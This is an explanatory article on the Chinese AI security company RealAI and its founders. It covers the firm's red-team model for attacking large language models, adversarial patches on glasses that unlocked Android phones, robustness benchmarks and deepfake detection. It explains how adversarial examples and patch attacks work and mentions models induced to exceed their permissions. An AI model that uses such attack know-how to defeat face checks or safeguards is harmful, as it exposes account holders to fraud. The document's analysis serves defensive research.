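# RealAI (瑞莱智慧), Tian Tian and Zhu Jun: a Chinese AI security company and its leaders

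## The company, its founders and its business

RealAI (瑞莱智慧) is a Beijing company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems and sells protection against them. It started in July 2018 with backing from Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Tian Tian (田天) is its chief executive. Zhu Jun (朱军), a co-founder, is a Tsinghua professor of computer science who publishes in English as Jun Zhu. The company's customers are institutions, mainly banks, government departments and police. Its investors include a Beijing fund for the AI industry and a fund of China Merchants Group, a state-owned conglomerate.

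According to Beijing Youth Daily's (北京青年报) *这个团队给AI大模型装“护栏”* (2026), Tian defines RealAI as an AI security company, and its work on large language models covers both attack and defence. RealAI's engineers built a red-team model that attacks the leading models on the market to find their failures. They also fit guardrails, which are filters or added training that keep a model's output within set rules. RealSafe-R1, a safety-trained version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, is part of the defensive work.

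### Anquan, adversarial examples and robustness

The word Tian uses for the company's field, *anquan* (安全), means both safety (a system does no harm) and security (it withstands attackers). English has separate words for these, so translators have to choose, and their choices differ. *AI Technology Provider RealAI Completes New Round of Strategic Financing* (Notrice, 2024), on the business site EqualOcean, called RealAI an "AI security infrastructure provider". Two months later, *China's RealAI Launches World's First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool* (Sun, 2024), on the news site TMTPost, called it an AI safety company.

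With language models, the two meanings of *anquan* overlap. Wu Shizhong, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a security conference in September 2026 that hackers breaking in are no longer the only great danger. Wu also listed bias, hallucination, the opacity of the algorithm, and models that someone has induced to exceed their permissions. Hu Shujuan (胡淑娟, 2026) reported the speech for the financial outlet Yicai in *AI大模型重构安全攻防*. The last danger Wu listed is both an attack and a harmful behaviour, and a Chinese speaker can call everything on the list an *anquan* problem without choosing between the two meanings.

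RealAI grew out of work on an older and narrower problem, the adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that an AI model misreads it. Suppose a model decides whether a picture shows a stop sign by multiplying the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 255, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and then adding up the results. A total above zero means "stop sign", and this picture scores +300. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 4 steps and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 4. Each change lowers the total by only 0.04, but all 10,000 together lower it by 400, to −100. The model no longer detects a stop sign, though a person sees the same sign as before. Real networks are far more complicated than a weighted sum, but small changes add up in them in much the same way.

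Robustness is how far a model keeps giving correct answers when someone alters or attacks its input. Researchers measure it by fixing a budget for the attacker, often written

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where x is the original picture, x′ the altered one and ε the most that any single pixel value may move. They then count how many pictures the model still gets right. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, a paper with Zhu among its authors, did this for 55 models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The best design they studied kept more than 60% accuracy at a budget of 4/255, the same 4 steps as in the toy case. So even that model could get up to four pictures in ten wrong under changes that people would hardly notice.

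It reached that level through adversarial training, in which engineers attack the model as it learns and train it on the altered pictures. Liu and colleagues found that this method made models perform worse on most of their test sets of natural variation, such as unusual viewpoints or drawings in place of photographs. They also explain that two earlier teams disagreed about whether one family of networks was more robust than another because the teams had allowed attacks of different strengths. They propose plotting accuracy across a range of attack strengths instead. For anyone buying protection from a company like RealAI, a claim that a model is "robust" means little unless the seller says how strong an attack it allowed.

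### Tsinghua and "third-generation AI"

The institute that helped found RealAI was Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence (清华大学人工智能研究院). Notrice prints this Chinese name but gives the English name as the Institute for AI Industry Research, which is a different body (智能产业研究院). The computer scientist Nie Zaiqing has been a principal researcher at the industry institute since 2020, according to the Tsinghua staff profile *聂再清*. In a recruitment notice, RealAI (2025) gives the same Chinese name as Notrice and the same date, July 2018. The notice describes the institute's part as 依托…发起设立, roughly "founded with the support of", which leaves open whether the university took shares or supplied only people and ideas.

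Since then the company has described its aim as "third-generation AI" (第三代人工智能). The idea came from Zhang Bo (张钹), a senior Tsinghua computer scientist, who set it out in 2020 with Zhu Jun and their colleague Su Hang in a paper whose title translates as *Toward the Third Generation of Artificial Intelligence*. In their scheme, first-generation AI used knowledge and rules that experts wrote by hand. People could follow its reasoning, but it was laborious to build and failed in situations its rules didn't cover. The second generation, deep learning, extracts patterns from large amounts of data. It is much more accurate, but its answers are hard to explain and adversarial examples fool it. Zhang, Zhu and Su wanted a third generation that would combine knowledge with data, algorithms and computing power, which would make it easier to explain and harder to attack.

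Third-generation AI is a reasonable research programme, but in RealAI's publicity it has become more of a slogan. In its 2025 notice, the company promises third-generation AI that is secure, trustworthy, reliable and extensible, but customers have no agreed test for telling a third-generation product from a well-defended second-generation one.

### Zhu Jun

Zhu is the senior scientist of the two. According to Tsinghua University's *Jun Zhu*, a short biography, Zhu earned a first degree in computer science there in 2005 and a doctorate in 2009. Zhu then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, and later held an adjunct post there from 2015 to 2018. Zhu's field is statistical machine learning, which treats learning and decision-making as problems of probability. Zhu holds Tsinghua's Bosch chair in AI, named after the German engineering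 firm. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Jun Zhu* also lists Zhu as deputy director of the Institute for AI, which helped found RealAI. By May 2026 Zhu was also associate dean of Tsinghua's AI college, according to a conference biography from Tsinghua University (2026).

The 2023 robustness paper lists both Tsinghua and RealAI as affiliations for Zhu and for Dong Yinpeng, one of its two lead authors. Dong finished a doctorate under Zhu in 2022, stayed at Tsinghua as a postdoctoral researcher and became an assistant professor in its AI college in 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Yinpeng DONG*. The university laboratory and the company therefore shared researchers at least in 2023, and RealAI could draw on some of the field's most active specialists in attacks on image models. These affiliations are evidence of joint research, but they do not show that Zhu manages the business, and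 it is Tian who speaks for the company in the press.

*Jun Zhu*, a page on the organisation-chart site The Org, lists Zhu as co-founder and chief scientist, since March 2023, of ShengShu, which develops video-generation models. A filing or a statement from ShengShu would be better evidence. If the listing is right, one of RealAI's founders has an interest in both making synthetic video and detecting it. Better generators create demand for better detectors, and people who know how a generator works are well placed to spot its output. RealAI itself has advertised for computer-vision engineers to work on both generating and detecting AI content.

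### Tian Tian

Tian came from the same department. A Tsinghua computer science student named Tian Tian wrote *Max-Margin Majority Voting for Learning from Crowds* with Zhu in 2015, and the matching name, department and co-author make it very likely that this is the later chief executive. The paper deals with careless work among the large numbers of people companies pay to label data online. The usual fix is to give each item to several workers and take the majority answer, but this counts a careless worker's vote as much as a good one's. Tian and Zhu instead looked for vote weights that would put the winning label as far ahead of its rivals as possible. They then built a Bayesian version, which works with probabilities and models how each worker tends to confuse one label with another.

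In an article for the People's Daily, reprinted in Beijing Daily's (北京日报) *破解AI换脸把戏，他们用AI“见招拆招”* (2026), Tian describes studying Bayesian deep learning as a student and returning to it at RealAI. The method estimates the uncertainty in a neural network's predictions, and RealAI now uses it to detect deepfakes, which are images, video or voices that AI has generated or altered to imitate a real person. The article's byline lists Tian as a member of the expert committee of a national AI industry alliance (新一代人工智能产业技术创新战略联盟).

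### What RealAI sells, and to whom

RealAI divides the risks it deals with into two kinds. Inherent risks come from the model itself, as when a chatbot leaks data or follows a malicious instruction. Derived risks come from how people use AI, such as faking a face to get past an identity check. By April 2024 the company had a product line for each kind, whose names Notrice translates as "Large Model Security Base" and "AI-generated Content Detection Base". In June 2024 it added RealBelieve, a deepfake detector for ordinary users.

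Most of RealAI's work seems to be detecting AI forgeries for institutions, which *AI鉴伪，如何“道高一丈”?* (Beijing Daily website, 京报网, 2026) describes as its core business. For banks and government offices, RealAI checks that the face in an identity check is real. For internet regulators, it examines suspicious recordings that surface during big news events. The reporter visited its showroom in Tsinghua's science park, where the exhibits include clothing with a printed pattern that makes cameras miss the wearer and the glasses that fooled the face recognition of more than a dozen phones.

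Model security has a different kind of customer. Tian says in Beijing Daily that some companies were at first too nervous to use large models, but went ahead after RealAI tested and hardened their systems. Tian has a commercial interest in this account and gives no customer names or test results to support it.

Part of the business has little to do with security. RealAI also builds specialised language models, including one for government policy that is in use in Beijing, according to Notrice, and develops AI agents that help police with their cases. Its recruitment notice gives the specialised models the same prominence as AI security. The label "AI security company" therefore describes what distinguishes RealAI more accurately than it describes the company's full range of products.

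All counts of RealAI's customers come from the company, and they are hard to reconcile. In April 2024 the company claimed more than 300 leading enterprises, including national ministries and banks. In June 2024 Tian said it had over 100 clients in government, finance and other sectors, according to TMTPost. The May 2025 recruitment notice gave the number as "several hundred", including ministries and state-owned firms. Perhaps the largest figure includes trial users, or the smallest excludes some product lines. Without a definition of "customer", the counts are not very useful for measuring sales. The types of customer are easier to believe, since accounts from several years agree on them.

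### Investors and the market

The company described its April 2024 round as strategic financing and named one investor, the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund (北京市人工智能产业投资基金). The notice does not give the amount raised.

In July 2026 RealAI announced two further rounds, B1 and B2, worth several hundred million yuan together. Ke Yang (可杨, 2026), in *AI安全技术公司瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资*, names these investors:

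- Xinglian Capital (星连资本)
- a digital trade fund of China Merchants Group (招商局集团)
- Zhuoyuan Asia (卓源亚洲) and Zhuoyuan Capital (卓源资本)
- Fudi Venture Capital (福迪创投)
- the Shuimu Tsinghua Alumni Seed Fund (水木清华校友种子基金)

ChinaVenture's (投中网) *瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资* (2026) has the same list in the same words, so both outlets probably worked from a company announcement, and "several hundred million" is probably RealAI's own description. Neither report gives the exact amount, the split between the rounds or a valuation. RealAI plans to spend the money mainly on secure large-model systems and on getting large models accepted in critical business operations. Public bodies are now both customers of RealAI and investors in it, and Tsinghua alumni have joined Tsinghua professors in backing the company.

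Investors can point to forecasts of very fast growth in AI security. The research firm IDC predicts that revenue from AI security in China will rise from 4.41 billion yuan in 2025 to 34.03 billion in 2030, or about 50.5% a year, as Hu reports. Chinese cybersecurity as a whole is expected to grow about 8.9% a year from 2024 to 2029, with a market of roughly 80 billion yuan in 2026. AI security is still a small part of the industry, and companies have yet to decide on much of the spending behind IDC's 2030 figure.

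RealAI will have to compete for that growth with established network-security firms, which already have large sales forces and long-standing government contracts. One of them, DBAPPSecurity (安恒信息), launched an AI "digital employee" at the September 2026 conference that guards the systems of government bodies and companies around the clock. It also announced a service that will charge customers by the amount of AI processing each security task uses.

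## Unlocking phones with printed glasses

The glasses in RealAI's showroom appear to come from a test that the company publicised in January 2021. Kang (2021), in *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless*, reports that the team started with a photo of the target phone's owner and used an algorithm to compute a pattern for the area around the eyes. They printed the pattern, cut it out and stuck it to a glasses frame. A tester then put on the glasses and faced the phone, so the owner didn't have to be there.

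RealAI tried this on 20 phones. All 19 Android phones opened within 15 minutes, and the one iPhone, an iPhone 11, stayed locked. The Android phones covered the five biggest Chinese brands and ranged from cheap models to a flagship released the month before. The glasses also got testers past the face checks in about a dozen apps, including government and financial ones, and the team opened a bank account online in the owner's name. It isn't clear whether the 15 minutes applies to each phone or to all of them, or whether it includes computing the pattern. Kang doesn't say whether RealAI warned the phone makers or whether they replied.

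### A match is a score above a threshold

Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a long list of numbers, and pictures of the same person produce similar lists. The phone stores the owner's list at set-up, then compares each new face's list with it and unlocks if the similarity is above a threshold. Wang, Liu and colleagues write in *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* (2024) that the threshold depends on how often the developers are willing to let a stranger in.

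Suppose the list has only three numbers, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. To get the similarity of two faces, multiply the matching entries and add up the results. Identical lists score 1. Let the threshold be 0.70, and let the lists be:

- owner: (0.80, 0.60, 0)
- attacker: (0, 0.60, 0.80)
- attacker wearing the glasses: (0.48, 0.60, 0.64)

Without the glasses, the attacker's face has a similarity of 0.36 to the owner's, and the phone stays locked. With them, the similarity is 0.48 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.64 × 0, or about 0.74, and the phone opens. The disguised face is still more like the attacker's own, with a similarity of 0.87, but the phone only checks whether the similarity to the owner's face is above a threshold.

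### Patches that work on a model nobody can inspect

The printed pattern is an adversarial patch, an adversarial example confined to one area of the picture. Someone who can inspect a face recognition model can calculate which changes to the patch raise the score. Outsiders usually can't inspect the model in a phone, so they design the patch on a substitute model and hope it fools the phone's model too. How well a patch designed on one model works on another is called transferability. Patches can transfer because models trained on the same task tend to learn some of the same features.

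Kang doesn't identify RealAI's algorithm. The closest published guide is *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (2021), by Xiao, Gao, Zhu and colleagues from RealAI, Ant Financial, Tsinghua and two other universities. They found that patches tended to exploit quirks of the substitute model. As they allowed larger changes to the pixels, success on other models rose and then fell.

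Their solution was to allow only patches that resemble parts of a face. They took an image generator trained on photos of faces and searched its settings, which control features such as eye colour and eyebrow thickness, for a patch that raised the score. Any face recognition model has to respond to eyes and eyebrows, so such a patch should transfer better to other models. A control experiment supports this explanation. Patches from a generator trained on pictures of cars still fooled the substitute 98.5% of the time, but two other models only about 10% of the time. Patches from the face generator fooled those two models 58% and 46% of the time.

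For the main impersonation test, Xiao and colleagues took 400 pairs of photos of different people from each of two collections. They edited a patch in the shape of a glasses frame into one photo of each pair and checked whether a model matched it to the other. They used each of three openly available models in turn as the substitute, and tested the patches on the other two models and two commercial services, Face++ and Aliyun. As a baseline, they pasted the same region of the target person's face onto the attacker's.

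| Model under attack | Success with face-like patch | Success with pasted face region |
|---|---|---|
| Open models | 24–66% | 18–47% |
| Face++ | 9–35% | 18–24% |
| Aliyun | 4–20% | 3–9% |

The paper's description of the new method as significantly better than pasting is true for two of the three substitutes. Patches designed on the third, FaceNet, did worse than pasting in seven of eight comparisons, so an attacker who picks the wrong substitute might do better by pasting.

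Avoiding recognition was much easier than impersonating someone else. The face-like patches stopped Aliyun from recognising the wearer at least 98% of the time. A strict matching threshold would explain both Aliyun results, since it makes false matches rare but also makes it easier to prevent a true match.

The physical test used one volunteer, who wore printed glasses designed to imitate three people. The researchers scored 100 video frames for each target and reported average similarity but no success rate. On one model, the averages for the three targets were 27, 21 and 12 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match, so the result depended heavily on whom the volunteer was imitating.

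### What 19 out of 19 proves

One success is enough to show that an attack is possible, and RealAI reported 19 on phones sold in shops. We can't tell from these results how often the attack would work with a different attacker, victim or phone.

The company chose the phones and ran the test itself. According to Java Architect Essentials in *RealAI Demonstrates 15‑Minute Adversarial Attack on Android Face‑Unlock Using Custom Glasses*, a summary on a programming site and a weak source, the team enrolled the same face on all 20 phones. If so, the test was closer to one trial repeated on 19 phones than to 19 separate trials, because a tester who happened to resemble the owner would have had an advantage on every phone.

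Repeated attempts could also explain why the demonstration looks much stronger than the paper. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Attempts by the same person in the same glasses aren't really independent, but small changes in angle and lighting affect the result, and 15 minutes is enough time for many tries.

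A more serious gap is that Kang reports no controls. We don't know whether the phones would have opened for the tester in ordinary glasses, for the owner's eyes printed without any algorithm, or for a plain photo of the owner. The photo is the most important control because many phones can be unlocked with one. Speight, in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*, reports that the British consumer group Which? had tested 208 phones since October 2022 and opened 133 (64%) with a printed photo. Some of RealAI's 19 phones might also have opened for a photo.

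The glasses have an advantage over a photo when a system checks for spoofing before it compares faces, as many do. A photo is flat and doesn't blink, but someone wearing the glasses is a live person with a real head and so should pass many of those checks. This may be why the method worked on banking apps, which have more reason than a lock screen to check for a live face.

### Cheaper attacks

Even then, a criminal might not choose the glasses. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu (Yumeng Zhu, not RealAI's co-founder) and colleagues (2024) tried a much cruder method. They shone coloured light on a printed photo of the victim, using a lamp and tripod that together cost less than $38. In the best set-up, this fooled an open anti-spoofing model 96% of the time, compared with 7% for the photo alone, and got through the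 whole recognition process 88% of the time.

Cao and colleagues also surveyed 40 people who work in the industry. Of these, 78% thought visible attacks such as patches and coloured light were more harmful in practice than imperceptible changes to an image, and 98% thought they were easier to carry out. Patches ranked among the three most harmful types but well below coloured light for ease of use, because each one needs careful computation and is hard to mass-produce. The respondents came from an online piecework site and were rating the researchers' own attack against others, so the ranking is only rough evidence. RealAI said the core algorithm was hard to develop, and that the danger would grow if somebody released it openly.

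In the same study, the coloured light worked only 10.6% and 3.2% of the time against two companies' commercial anti-spoofing models. The team couldn't tune the colours to those models, and the commercial systems rejected many pictures before they reached the anti-spoofing model. Laboratory rates can therefore be badly misleading, which is a good reason not to read RealAI's 19 out of 19 as a general success rate.

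### What phone makers have changed

Phones have improved unevenly since 2021, and no evidence links the improvements to RealAI's test. In the Which? figures, the share of phones that a photo could fool rose from 53% in 2023 to 72% in 2024, then fell to 63% in 2025. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) similarly reports that, in a consumer association's tests, a photo opened 69% of the phones tested since June 2023 and still on sale, compared with 43% three years earlier.

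Some makers have done much better. Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones resisted the photo, unlike the S25 range. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 use an ordinary flat camera image but meet Class 3, Android's strictest standard for face unlock, which makes them secure enough for payments. Apple's Face ID and some Honor "Pro" phones measure the shape of the face in three dimensions. A flat printed pattern doesn't change the shape of the wearer's head, which probably explains why RealAI's iPhone stayed locked, though one phone is weak evidence. But The Next Web's *Researchers break iPhone's FaceID by putting modified glasses on unconscious people* (2019) describes how Tencent researchers unlocked an iPhone by putting taped glasses on its unconscious owner.

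Other makers have mostly limited what face unlock can do. Fairphone told Which? that Android blocks its face unlock from financial apps. Honor and Motorola described the feature on their cheaper phones as a convenience, and Motorola's phones require a code after a restart or four idle hours. These limits reduce the damage from a stolen phone but do less to protect apps that run their own face checks through the camera. RealAI got past those checks too. In 2023 researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong scanned more than 18,000 apps and found about 300 with face recognition components that an attacker could bypass using still photos. They contacted the affected software companies.

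The consumer tests used photos, not adversarial glasses, so they can't show whether a 2026 phone would resist RealAI's method. Attack methods have also changed. Wang and colleagues point out that a printed pattern can't adapt to changing light, so they put an adjustable infrared laser on the glasses instead. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* presents a method that targets the face comparison and the spoofing check together.

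### Measuring a defence

RealAI's researchers have also worked on measuring how well models withstand attacks. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), Zhu and RealAI's Zihao Xiao, later first author of the patch paper, helped test 16 image classifiers, most of them with some defence, against 15 attack methods. On small photos, an undefended network's accuracy fell from 92.6% to zero under a standard attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. An adversarially trained network started lower, at 84.9%, but fell only to 56.8%.

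Those figures describe one attack at one strength. Dong and colleagues introduced the robustness curve, which plots accuracy against attack strength. Liu and colleagues later recommended it. Two of the best defences were TRADES and PGD-AT, and TRADES was more accurate when the limit was about 13 steps but less accurate when it was about 38. A second curve plots accuracy against the attacker's effort, counted in rounds of computation or queries to the model. Accuracy also depends on the type of attack. One defence that adds random noise kept 79.7% accuracy against an attacker who could only query the model, but 23.5% against one who could see inside it.

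The 2023 study by Liu and colleagues updated the method with larger networks. The strongest earlier model they tested kept 49.6% accuracy at 4 steps on ImageNet, while their own best kept 60% or more. They also found that adversarial examples transferred less well between convolutional networks and transformers, the two main families of image network, than within a family. An attacker would therefore benefit from knowing which kind of network a phone uses.

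Progress since then looks slow. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested more models on the same 1,000 images. One of them, a 2024 model built on the mid-sized transformer design Swin-B, kept 53.1% accuracy at 4 steps. Liu and colleagues had reached 57.3% with the same design, though the 2024 model did better on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 defended models in the largest category of RobustBench, the main public ranking, and the newest is from 2024.

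High scores on these benchmarks wouldn't guarantee protection against the glasses. The benchmarks allow small changes across the whole picture, while a patch such as the glasses makes large changes in one place. A model that resists one kind of attack often fails against another. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites an experiment with 16 models and nine attacks in which accuracy under the worst attack fell below random guessing. When Cao and colleagues applied standard adversarial training to their anti-spoofing model, it scored 0.51 on a mix of clean and coloured pictures, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

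In 2021, RealAI advised adding a module that detects adversarial examples. Cao and colleagues tested two such detectors against the coloured light, which scored 0.52 and 0.71 on the same scale. Neither score measures how well a detector designed for printed glasses would work.

ARES, a platform for attacking and scoring image models, is the one testing tool that clearly came out of this research. Liu and colleagues released it as free, open-source code. RealAI sells model testing and shares researchers with the project, so the two probably have some methods in common, but it isn't clear whether any of the company's paid products were developed from ARES.

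## Detecting deepfakes

Printed glasses that fool face recognition take skill to make. A deepfake video can also fool it with less work, and criminals have used such videos to deceive both people and machines.

In the best-known fraud against a person, which came to light in February 2024, an employee of a Hong Kong company paid out about HK$200 million after a video conference with what appeared to be a senior manager. According to TMTPost, the fraudsters had recreated the chief financial officer's face and voice from publicly available material. The British engineering firm Arup later confirmed that it was the victim. Sixth Tone's *China Has a Problem With AI Fraud* reports that RealAI put losses from AI fraud at 16.7 million yuan for 2023 and 185.7 million for roughly the first half of 2024. The Hong Kong fraud may account for nearly all of the second figure, and so for the apparent elevenfold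 rise, because HK$200 million is about 185 million yuan.

China National Radio's (央广网) *能点头、会眨眼，却不是真人！* (2026) describes a Hangzhou court case in which two people used deepfakes to get past the face checks on shopping accounts. They collected strangers' photos, phone numbers and identity details, then generated videos of the victims nodding and blinking. A face check has to establish that the face matches the account holder's and that it belongs to a live person. The stolen photos supplied the matching face, and the generated movements made it appear live. The pair had also installed a virtual camera on the phone, a program that passes a prepared video to an app in place of the real camera's picture. They sold the addresses and shopping-cart data they found in the accounts.

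Other criminals play the video on a high-definition screen in front of a real camera. Tian told Beijing Youth Daily that stopping this is one practical use of RealAI's product.

### From DeepReal to RealBelieve

RealAI launched its detector, DeepReal, at a Shanghai conference in July 2021. Ma Aiping (马爱平, 2021) reports in *基于第三代人工智能的DeepReal深度伪造内容检测平台推出* that it was more than 99% accurate on academic datasets and on online fakes made with popular tools such as the face-swapping app ZAO. DeepReal took 30 milliseconds per frame, or about 33 frames a second, fast enough for ordinary video, though Ma doesn't say what hardware it ran on. The company expected customers to use it to screen online content, review face photos and check images offered as evidence.

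Two years later, RealAI's co-founder Xiao Zihao (萧子豪), who also led the work on face-like patches, gave Xinmin Weekly (新民周刊, 2023) a figure of 99.9% on public datasets. Xiao said only that performance in commercial use was among the best in the industry. By then the company's detectors were blocking deepfakes in identity checks at some financial institutions and finding livestreams that used AI copies of celebrities to sell goods.

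In June 2024, RealAI announced RealBelieve, its first detector for private users. It checks text, images, video and audio that users upload, and a browser plugin warns them of AI-generated content as they browse. It also checks faces in live video, including Zoom calls. Xiao told Sixth Tone that the launch of OpenAI's video generator Sora that February had prompted the project. The project took three months, mostly spent shrinking the existing business tools to run on an ordinary computer.

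TMTPost called RealBelieve the world's first product to detect AI-generated content in real time. According to Sixth Tone, the company made the narrower claim that it was the first such tool released in China. Intel had announced a real-time deepfake detector, FakeCatcher, in November 2022, so the wider claim is best read as promotion.

RealAI also said RealBelieve could flag content that is "over 90% AI-generated" within milliseconds. A buyer can't tell from this claim how many fakes RealBelieve catches or how often it flags genuine content. It is also unclear what the 90% measures. In a face-swapped call, the background, the body and sometimes the voice are real, so the synthetic share may be far below 90%. Xiao said such mixtures of human and AI content were the company's biggest difficulty.

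The 2024 release was a beta test with no date for a full launch. In November 2026 Beijing Daily described RealAI's detection work at length without naming either RealBelieve or DeepReal. It also reported that public apps, such as the National Anti-Fraud Centre's, only check files that users upload and can't protect a live call. Several companies were developing automatic warnings for phones, but most were still working with manufacturers to get them installed. The report would probably have been different if RealBelieve had caught on. Most likely the consumer tool never got far beyond its test, and RealAI went back to selling detection to institutions.

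### How a detector works

Xiao said RealAI looks for two kinds of trace. Swapping a face means editing each frame, and the edited area has different marks from those left by a camera. The video may also show something a real person wouldn't do, such as going a long time without blinking. A detector can also compare neighbouring frames, because a generator may draw the same face slightly differently from one frame to the next.

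Forensic examiners use similar clues. In CCTV News's (央视新闻) *如何发现隐藏在声音、视频背后的伪造痕迹？* (2026), examiners in China go through a three-person video meeting frame by frame. Two participants' eyes never fully close when they blink, part of a tooth disappears, and some hair briefly vanishes, which shows that both are face swaps. The third participant is real but looked the most fake at first glance because the picture quality was the worst. In a sound recording, a change in the background noise can reveal that someone has spliced in words from another device.

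To build an automatic detector, engineers collect genuine and fake videos, label them, and train a neural network to give each one a score p, its estimated probability that the video is fake. For a fake video, a common penalty is −ln(p), which is about 0.1 for a score of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a score of 0.1. For a genuine video, the penalty is −ln(1 − p). Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average penalty. The engineers then choose a threshold above which the system raises an alarm.

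A network trained this way can learn to rely on any clue that separates the two groups, including an accidental one. Suppose every fake in the training set comes from tools that blur the jawline where they blend in the new face. The network can score almost perfectly by detecting blurred jawlines. A newer generator that draws the whole frame leaves no blended edge, so its videos may pass as genuine. Xiao and colleagues had run into much the same problem with their adversarial patches.

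Compression makes detection even harder. Zeng Jinhua (曾锦华), one of the examiners in the CCTV report, says many traces of forgery disappear when a video loses quality in transmission. Even after trying every available tool, an examiner can say only that there is no sign of forgery, which is weaker than saying the recording is genuine.

In a People's Daily article, Tian compares traditional detection to hunting criminals with a fixed album of mugshots. It does reasonably well on known forgery methods, but its performance drops sharply on new ones. Tian writes that for a time the team was always chasing the latest forgery, and that its first methods weren't very accurate. This is hard to reconcile with the "above 99%" figure unless that figure applied only to the kinds of fake the company had already collected, which is how Ma and Xinmin Weekly report it.

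RealAI now has a special team that follows new generators week by week, attacks them and tries to reproduce how they work. It has also built its detector as a Bayesian neural network, the method Tian studied as a student. A Bayesian network has a range of likely values for each weight, rather than the single fixed value used in an ordinary network. The detector draws from those ranges several times and compares the results. If five draws give a video scores of 0.96, 0.94, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.98, the consistently high scores indicate that it is fake. If they give 0.95, 0.15, 0.70, 0.30 and 0.90, the wide spread matters more than the average of 0.60, because it means the video may come from an unfamiliar generator and a person should check it.

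The draws can agree that a sample is fake as well as that it is genuine, so Beijing Daily can't be quite right that agreement is strong evidence of a genuine sample. The draws can also agree and be wrong, because they all depend on the same training data. RealAI's public accounts of the method include no figures for how much it helps with new forgeries.

### Laboratory scores and real forgeries

Independent tests show how large the drop can be. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024. The material came from social media and users of a deepfake-detection site, and covered 88 websites and 52 languages. The team ran leading open-source detectors on it and compared their scores with those on older academic datasets.

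The team measured performance by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images on the new material than on the academic collections. A drop of that size would take a detector from an AUC close to 1 to near the level of guessing. Commercial detectors and models that the team retrained on the new material did better than the open-source detectors, but none matched human forensic analysts.

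People often send a file to a detection site because they can't tell whether it is real, so the files in this collection may be harder to judge than the average online video. But in *Towards Real-World Deepfake Detection*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion using fakes they made themselves. They created more than 60,000 fake face images and 1,000 videos with nine commercial online platforms, whose methods outsiders can't inspect, and found that existing detectors performed poorly on them.

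For a company that sells detection, the useful score is therefore the one for deepfakes from generators missing from its training data. RealAI's scores of 99% and 99.9% do not come from that kind of test. Wei Jiaqi (危嘉祺), a specialist at the security firm Tianyi, calls for such tests in Cui Shuang's (崔爽) *“AI脸”认证过关，人脸识别安全防护需升级* (2026).

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 video calls are fake, and that a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of genuine calls. On average, it will catch 9.5 fakes and flag about 200 of the 9,990 genuine calls, so only about 4.5% of its alarms will be correct.

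This detector is 98% accurate overall. A program that labelled all 10,000 calls genuine would be 99.9% accurate but catch no fakes, so an accuracy figure is of little use without the share of fakes in the test.

The same detector does much better where fakes are more common:

| Fakes among 10,000 calls | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% |
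| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 2,000 | 1,900 | 160 | 92% |

A bank can handle the alarms in the first row if it responds to each one with another check instead of automatically refusing the customer. At five minutes per check, 209 alarms would take staff about 17 hours, which is worthwhile if it stops nine large thefts. Automatic refusal would lock out 200 honest customers. To make half the alarms correct without catching fewer fakes, the bank would need to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

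Banks can also use evidence other than the face. A bank employee told China National Radio that remote checks may examine image noise, lighting, skin texture and depth. Wei recommends checking whether the phone itself is trustworthy and whether someone is feeding video into the app, which would directly counter the virtual camera in Hangzhou. Zhang Xiaohan (张晓寒), a researcher at Fudan University, points out that running complex checks on every request may cost too much. A bank could reserve those checks for large transfers or unfamiliar phones, where fakes should be more common.

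Zhang advises users to turn on a second authentication factor, such as a code sent to the phone. That would have made the Hangzhou scheme harder, but Yang Jinwei (杨金威), who runs RealAI's deepfake-detection department, told Beijing Daily that many fraud victims had clicked a bad link and installed malware that stole their codes.

A private user is worse off. Someone who makes ten video calls a week would get about ten false alarms a year from this detector. Even if one call in 1,000 were fake, which is surely too high for calls among friends and family, they would receive a fake call only about once every two years. Most people would soon learn to ignore the warnings. The detector would be far more useful if people ran it only when a caller asked for money, since those calls are much more likely to be fake.

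Scammers also have good tools for live calls. 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* describes a test of Haotian AI, a Chinese program marketed to scammers that swaps the user's face on WhatsApp, Zoom and Teams. One simple check is to ask the caller to pass a hand in front of their face. When another Beijing company demonstrated this for Beijing Daily, the hand turned partly transparent and the caller's glasses seemed to float on top of it. The best generators may pass this test, so it is safer to hang up and call back on a known number, which the employee in Hong Kong could have done without any software.

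### Labelling at the source

China's government has also tried to have synthetic content labelled when it is made. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued labelling measures (人工智能生成合成内容标识办法) in March 2025, which took effect on 1 September 2025. They extend rules on "deep synthesis" from January 2023, which already required labels on content that could mislead the public.

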